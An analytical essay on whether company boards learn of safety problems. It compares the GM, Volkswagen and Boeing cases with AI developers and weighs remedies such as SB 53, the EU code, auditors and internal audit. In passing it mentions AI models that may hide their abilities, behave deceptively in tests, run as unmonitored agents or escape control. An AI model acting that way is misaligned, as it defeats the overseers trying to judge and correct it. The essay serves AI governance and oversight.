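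On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause is the best evidence against the idea that competition leaves executives no choice, especially since Anthropic had listed its shares only eleven days before the announcement. OpenAI's two pauses in training are further evidence against it.

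However, the pause does not show what directors know. It concerns general release, and a model that staff use internally could still cause the kind of harm that Anthropic expects to arise first inside AI companies. A decision to pause also does not show whether the board asked for it, approved it or heard about it afterwards.

The shortage of experts also resembles the earlier cases. Blue Bell's directors could have understood a list of positive listeria tests, but few people can judge a long argument about whether a model is hiding its abilities. Most of the people with that expertise work for a developer, used to work for one or hope to. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed", because companies do not have to publish much about it.

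### Reasons to expect something different

AI developers publish far more about their problems than the earlier companies did before they were caught. They release system cards, which describe how they tested a new model and what they found. Anthropic's August Risk Report ran to 186 pages. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several failures that the company disclosed in those pages, including training a model directly on misaligned behaviour and leaving unrestricted agents unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. A director who read that list would know more about what had gone wrong than GM's board learned about the ignition switch in twelve years.

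Publication also makes some ways of withholding information from directors harder. Giving them a rosier account than the one on the company's website would be risky, since employees could compare the two. Anthropic shares its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of objecting publicly to a false statement, the chance that at least one would object is 87 per cent (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). For the roughly thirty people who knew about Uber's stolen data, the same calculation gives 26 per cent. Employees influence one another, however, and all might share a mistaken belief, as GM's engineers did. Still, the comparison suggests that a lie in a widely read document is less likely to last than one in a board paper.

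Staff at AI developers also seem more willing to speak up than most employees. OpenAI's chief scientist took his concerns to the independent directors, and a junior colleague told one of them about the release in India. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz, often a harsh critic, credits Anthropic with a "relatively strong" safety culture but still considers it inadequate.

All of this depends on what people choose to write down. METR thought less of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing the withheld examples, so a long public report can still give a flattering picture. The reports also mainly cover the companies that write them. Anthropic supplies much of the evidence in this comparison because it has published so much. Directors at a more secretive developer could be much worse informed without outsiders being able to tell.

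The most fundamental difference is that nobody has settled what counts as a defect in an AI model. A brake controller that fails three tests in 200 has a fault, and an investigator can later establish who knew about it. If a model behaves deceptively in three tests out of 200, the cause might be a dangerous tendency, a badly designed test or the model treating an obviously artificial situation as role-play. Experts can disagree in good faith about the cause, and an executive who tells the board that the risk is low may be honestly mistaken.

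This makes the parallel with Theranos and Uber, where people knew the facts and hid them, weaker than the parallel with GM, because a problem is easiest to relabel when there is no agreed label for it. It also makes concealment harder to prove, because if staff were divided, almost any summary will match something in the files.

Directors can reduce the problem by asking for disagreements as well as conclusions. Anthropic's policy already requires executives to send the board internal criticism of each Risk Report. If directors received that criticism in its original wording, they could see how many specialists disagreed and why. If the criticism became shorter and milder from one report to the next while outside reviewers stayed just as worried, someone inside the company would probably be filtering it.

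## Whether reporting routes that bypass executives work

Employees' criticism can help directors only if it reaches them. After a scandal, companies usually promise better ways to deliver it. The results of those promises are useful evidence about why boards stay uninformed, because each of the four explanations calls for a different remedy.

| Explanation | Matching remedy | How the remedy can fail |
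|---|---|---|
| Deception | Replace the chief executive, or give directors a source that executives do not control | Someone lower down misleads the new chief executive, as at Uber |
| Loss on the way up | Escalation rules and a second route | Both routes share a mistaken belief, as at GM |
| Pressure with deniability | Protect employees who speak, and record whom they told | Employees do not trust the protection |
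| Boards that do not ask | Make directors liable, and set up a safety committee | The committee meets regularly and hears only good news |

After a scandal, companies adopt several remedies at once, often while prosecutors are watching, so a success does little to show which explanation is right. Failures are more informative because they show where bad news was still blocked after a company had applied a remedy.

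### General Motors: a new rule for the lawyers

In its 2014 reforms, GM mostly assumed that warnings had got lost. According to DBusiness, the company put one vice-president in charge of safety, added 35 product safety investigators and moved recall decisions to its highest levels. It also started Speak Up for Safety, a programme that encouraged employees to report possible dangers quickly. Fifteen people left the company over the ignition switch, and GM disciplined five more.

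The board also promised to bring back a separate risk committee. This was the least convincing reform, because the old committee had never heard the lawyers' early warnings about the airbags.

A change to the rules for GM's lawyers was more promising. Michael Millikin, the general counsel, told the Senate in July 2014 that he would now review every case involving a death or serious injury before GM settled it or took it to trial. Under that rule, the fatal Cobalt case that GM settled for $5 million in 2013 would have reached him.

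GM announced 84 recalls in 2014, covering about 30 million vehicles worldwide. The original ignition switch recall accounted for a small part of that total. The surge suggests that GM had been slow to act on many other defects, but it is weak evidence that employees had begun to speak up. GM was under criminal investigation and reviewing its old files, which could have led to the recalls without any new reports from employees.

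In its 2015 agreement with prosecutors, GM accepted an independent monitor for three years. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the monitor was to review GM's public statements about safety, its recall process and how its engineers shared data. These subjects made sense because an unchanged part number had misled GM's investigators for years. The court dismissed the charges in September 2018 at the prosecutors' request, which implies that GM had kept its promises. But neither GM nor the monitor appears to have published how many warnings from employees reached the directors.

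A later dispute provides limited evidence of how GM behaved after the reforms. From 2016 it petitioned NHTSA to exempt its trucks from a recall of airbags made by the supplier Takata, some of which had exploded in other companies' cars. GM argued that tests showed the airbags in its trucks were safe. NHTSA rejected the argument in November 2020, and GM recalled 5.9 million vehicles. The company had resisted an expensive recall for four years, but this time it did so openly, and the regulator had GM's test data.

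### Volkswagen: a certified programme

By the time Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty in January 2017, it had reorganised its whistleblower system, begun to audit new rules for engine development and put one member of its management board in charge of legal affairs and compliance. The U.S. Department of Justice gave the company credit for these steps but noted that the work "remains incomplete".

Christine Hohmann-Dennhardt, a former judge and the first person to hold the new post, left at the end of that month, after thirteen months. Volkswagen cited differences over her responsibilities. Her seat gave her direct access to the chief executive, but it also made her a colleague of the executives whose conduct she was supposed to check.

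Volkswagen also accepted a monitor for up to three years. The monitor, former US deputy attorney general Larry Thompson, finished his work in September 2020 and certified the company's compliance programme. His certification is evidence that suitable procedures existed, but weaker evidence that an engineer who found another defeat device would use them.

Volkswagen's engineers objected repeatedly even without a whistleblower system, but managers overruled them. Such a system would have helped only if it had sent their objections past the heads of both engine development and quality management, to somebody with no stake in the engine.

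### Boeing: a safety committee and a missing record

Boeing is the strongest evidence against the idea that a board committee solves the problem. Its directors set up an Aerospace Safety Committee in August 2019, five months after the second 737 MAX crash. Employees could also report concerns through an internal system called Speak Up.

On 5 January 2024, a panel that filled an unused doorway blew out of an almost new Boeing 737 MAX 9 during an Alaska Airlines flight. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the four bolts meant to hold this "door plug" in place were missing. Workers at the factory had opened the panel so that others could repair some rivets, and nobody had put the bolts back. Nobody had made the required record of the removal either, so nothing prompted inspectors to check the panel.

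No reporting route could have carried this warning to the directors, because no one had written the information down. The committee could still have asked how often workers did jobs without recording them. When inspectors from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) examined 737 MAX production after the accident, Boeing failed 33 of 89 checks, according to *The New York Times*. With their own inspectors, the directors might have had a similar figure a year earlier.

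Seven weeks after the accident, an expert panel appointed by the FAA published a review of Boeing's safety culture. Congress had ordered the review after the two crashes, and it did not cover the door plug. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of documents, interviewed over 250 people, and made 27 findings and 53 recommendations. It described a "disconnect" between senior managers and other staff over safety.

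They also found that employees hesitated to report problems because they feared retaliation. Boeing had reorganised the unit of engineers who approve designs on the FAA's behalf, which left managers fewer ways to interfere with them. But managers could still punish these engineers through their pay or the rankings that decided who would be sent home in a downturn.

Boeing had therefore set up a committee to make its board ask about safety, but employees lower down were still afraid to report problems. One accident does not prove that the committee was useless, since it may have prevented others. The panel's findings are stronger evidence, because they describe a general reluctance to report problems nearly five years after the board began overseeing safety.

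### Why a rise in reports is ambiguous

Boeing announced that employees' Speak Up reports rose by more than 500 per cent between the first two months of 2023 and the same months of 2024, and treated the increase as a sign of progress. But employees may also have found more defects, or reported old ones because a frightening accident had prompted managers to ask about them.

The number of reports depends on how many problems employees notice and what share of them they report. Suppose employees notice 1,000 problems and report 10 per cent of them, which makes 100 reports. If the number of reports rises to 600, employees may be reporting 60 per cent of 1,000 problems or 10 per cent of 6,000.

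A company can use an independent count of defects to tell whether the number of reports changed because employees became more or less candid or because the number of defects changed. If inspectors find 40 defects that employees must have seen, and employees had already reported 10 of them, the reporting rate is about 25 per cent, provided that these defects are typical. If employees had reported 20 out of 40 a year later, candour has improved, even if the total number of reports has fallen. The same method would give the share of warnings that people pass on, which is missing from the GM calculation. None of these companies appears to have published that share.

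*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, 2020), the best large study of hotlines, analysed records from a company that runs them for many American firms. Firms with more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less to settle them. This does not prove that hotlines prevent trouble, because well-run firms may simply have both more reports and fewer lawsuits. Still, the results suggest that directors have more reason to worry about an unused hotline than a busy one.

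### California's anonymous channel

California's *SB 53*, which became law in September 2025, requires large AI developers to let certain employees report dangers anonymously inside the company. The company must tell the employee every month what it is doing about the report. It must also share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, as Tech Policy Press' *California's new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections* explains. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person.

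That exception matters because many of the people in the earlier cases would have been reporting on their own chief executive. Under a rule like California's, Theranos's other directors would have received Tyler Shultz's complaint about Elizabeth Holmes's laboratory in writing, not only through his grandfather.

The main weakness of SB 53's whistleblower protections is their definition of a reportable danger. A "catastrophic risk" must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a crime or cyberattack by a model acting largely without human supervision, or a model that escapes control. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research organisation, points out that a model could threaten hundreds of people in separate accidents without meeting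 this test. GM's ignition switch killed people in separate crashes.

Employees can report a problem more easily if the company has broken the law. SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requires them to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If a model was released without a safety review, as GPT-4 was in India, and the developer had promised one in its framework, an employee could report this without estimating how many people might die.

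LawAI identifies several other gaps:

- The protection for reporting catastrophic risks covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" critical safety incidents, and it is unclear how many people that includes.
- Contractors have no protection, although developers often hire them to test models, and neither do outside evaluators.
- An employee may use the channel in good faith, but can sue over retaliation only if she had reasonable cause for her belief. If her suspicion was honest but thin and her name leaks, she may have no claim.
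- The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating. A large developer has revenue of more than $500 million a year, so the fine is at most 0.002 per cent of that.

A lawsuit by the employee is a more serious threat than the fine, because she can claim damages and, once she has made an initial case, the company has to justify how it treated her.

The timetable is also odd, because the state could learn of an incident well before the company's board does. Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. An employee's report can wait up to three months for the next quarterly update to the directors. Volkswagen may similarly have confessed to American regulators before it told its supervisory board. A company can avoid this by telling its directors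 sooner, but the law does not require it to.

It is also unclear how many companies the law covers. In January 2026, LawAI knew of only one, OpenAI, that had both enough revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The number has probably grown since, but a developer that learns to train an equally dangerous model with less computing power could stay below the threshold.

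Employees can also report to California's attorney general. The office was hiring an AI expert when Transformer published *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*. It needs that expertise because a regulator can overlook evidence in its own files, as NHTSA did with GM's ignition switch.

### The European code

The European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further on paper. Companies can sign it to help show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must make the board, or another independent body, responsible for overseeing the most serious risks. They must also name somebody, such as the head of internal audit, to assure that body that the company's controls work. They may not retaliate against staff who report concerns about these risks to the authorities, and must remind staff of the company's whistleblower policy every year.

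The code therefore combines a requirement that the board ask about problems with a second reporting route and protection for people who speak up. It suggests that signs of a healthy culture include employees using the internal channels and the company acting on what they report.

The code's deadlines have the same flaw as California's. Signatories must give regulators a first report of a serious incident within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm, but the code sets no deadline for telling directors. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

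### Auditors whom the companies choose

Six companies made a broader promise in the United States on 29 September 2026, when the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX's xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: controls on models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the other three.

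The companies later agreed to deadlines. In early December, they agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committee meet by 31 January as well, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing anything. The accord is voluntary, though President Trump has called it morally binding.

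Blue Bell's board had no committee that was required to receive safety reports. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said boards would independently review what the auditors wrote, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). But Zuckerberg can replace Meta's directors, so its committee's independence will depend partly on him.

The published commitments don't specify who inside the company picks the auditor. By contrast, American law has since 2002 made a listed company's audit committee, not its executives, responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing its financial auditor.

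Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could produce a favourable report after agreeing to a narrow scope or checking controls it had helped design. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) warns that careful auditors will lose work to careless ones. Both writers' firms sell audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but there is good independent evidence for their concern.

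In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire and pay their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 of these factories. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Auditors chosen by the factories reported a suspicious number of readings just under the legal limit. The randomly assigned auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories they audited later polluted less.

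The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show whether the assignment, the fee or the repeat measurements mattered most. Measuring smoke is also much easier than judging whether a model hides its abilities. But the six companies could copy the arrangement without waiting for a law, by paying into a common fund that assigns the auditors. The main obstacle would be a shortage of qualified evaluators with no ties to any of the six.

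### Who appoints, who reads first and who can edit

A reporting route bypasses executives only if they cannot choose the reporter, delay the report or soften it.

| Route | Who chooses the reporter | Who sees the report first | Whether executives can edit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 channel | Employees come forward themselves | Whoever runs the channel for the company | Unclear: the company must share reports, but the law does not expressly ban summaries |
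| EU code | The company | The code does not specify | The code does not specify |
| Accord: internal team | The company | Probably the managers responsible for safety | Nothing published forbids it |
| Accord: outside auditor | The company | Not specified | Nothing published forbids it |
| Internal audit that reports to the board | Normally the chief executive, with the board's approval | Usually the managers under review, who comment on a draft | They can dispute findings, but the auditor decides what to write |

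Directors can close most of these gaps themselves, without a new law. The committee could hire the outside auditor, receive each report on the same day as management, and ask for the first draft whenever the final version is milder. If the chief executive objected to these steps, the objection would itself be useful information for the directors.

### Internal audit at AI developers

Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, argued in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023) that developers should adopt a model common in banking. In that model, the teams that build and test a product manage its risks, and a separate risk department advises and challenges them. Internal auditors check the work of both and report to the board. Schuett thought such auditors could give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and act as a contact for whistleblowers.

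He also acknowledged that internal audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on its staff's ability to spot bad practice. GM illustrates the last problem. Its general auditor reported to directors on risk, but the company had recorded the stalls as an inconvenience.

An auditor who checked only whether GM followed its procedures would have accepted that label, but one who had an airbag engineer reclassify a sample of complaints might have rejected it. Suppose an AI developer has classed 500 incidents as minor and 10 per cent of them are serious. A random sample of 30 has about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one serious incident (1 − 0.9³⁰). This works only if the auditor picks the sample and the reviewer would recognise a serious incident.

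### Paperwork without candour

Sceptics object that people write cautiously in formal reports and say what they really think elsewhere. The GM and Uber cases support this objection. GM discouraged words such as "dangerous", and Uber's security team kept careful records that called a payment to hackers a bounty. Anyone writing a report that might reach a regulator or a plaintiff's lawyer has a reason to be vague.

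At OpenAI, too, the directors learned about the release in India from a private conversation rather than a formal briefing. But that conversation happened only because one employee was willing to approach one director, and an informal conversation leaves no record for the rest of the board to check. Directors probably need both private conversations with safety staff, from which they can learn what to ask, and written reports, which make it harder for an executive to deny having known the answer.

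Aviation has a partial solution. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes and hazards to NASA instead of to the FAA, which can suspend their licences. NASA removes the names before it shares the reports. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The system has collected more than two million reports, because people benefit from using it.

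The system pilots use to report safety problems would be harder to copy for AI. A pilot can be hard to identify from a report because there are thousands of similar flights, but only a handful of people may have seen a particular model misbehave in a particular test. Their managers could often guess who had written the report, even with the name removed.
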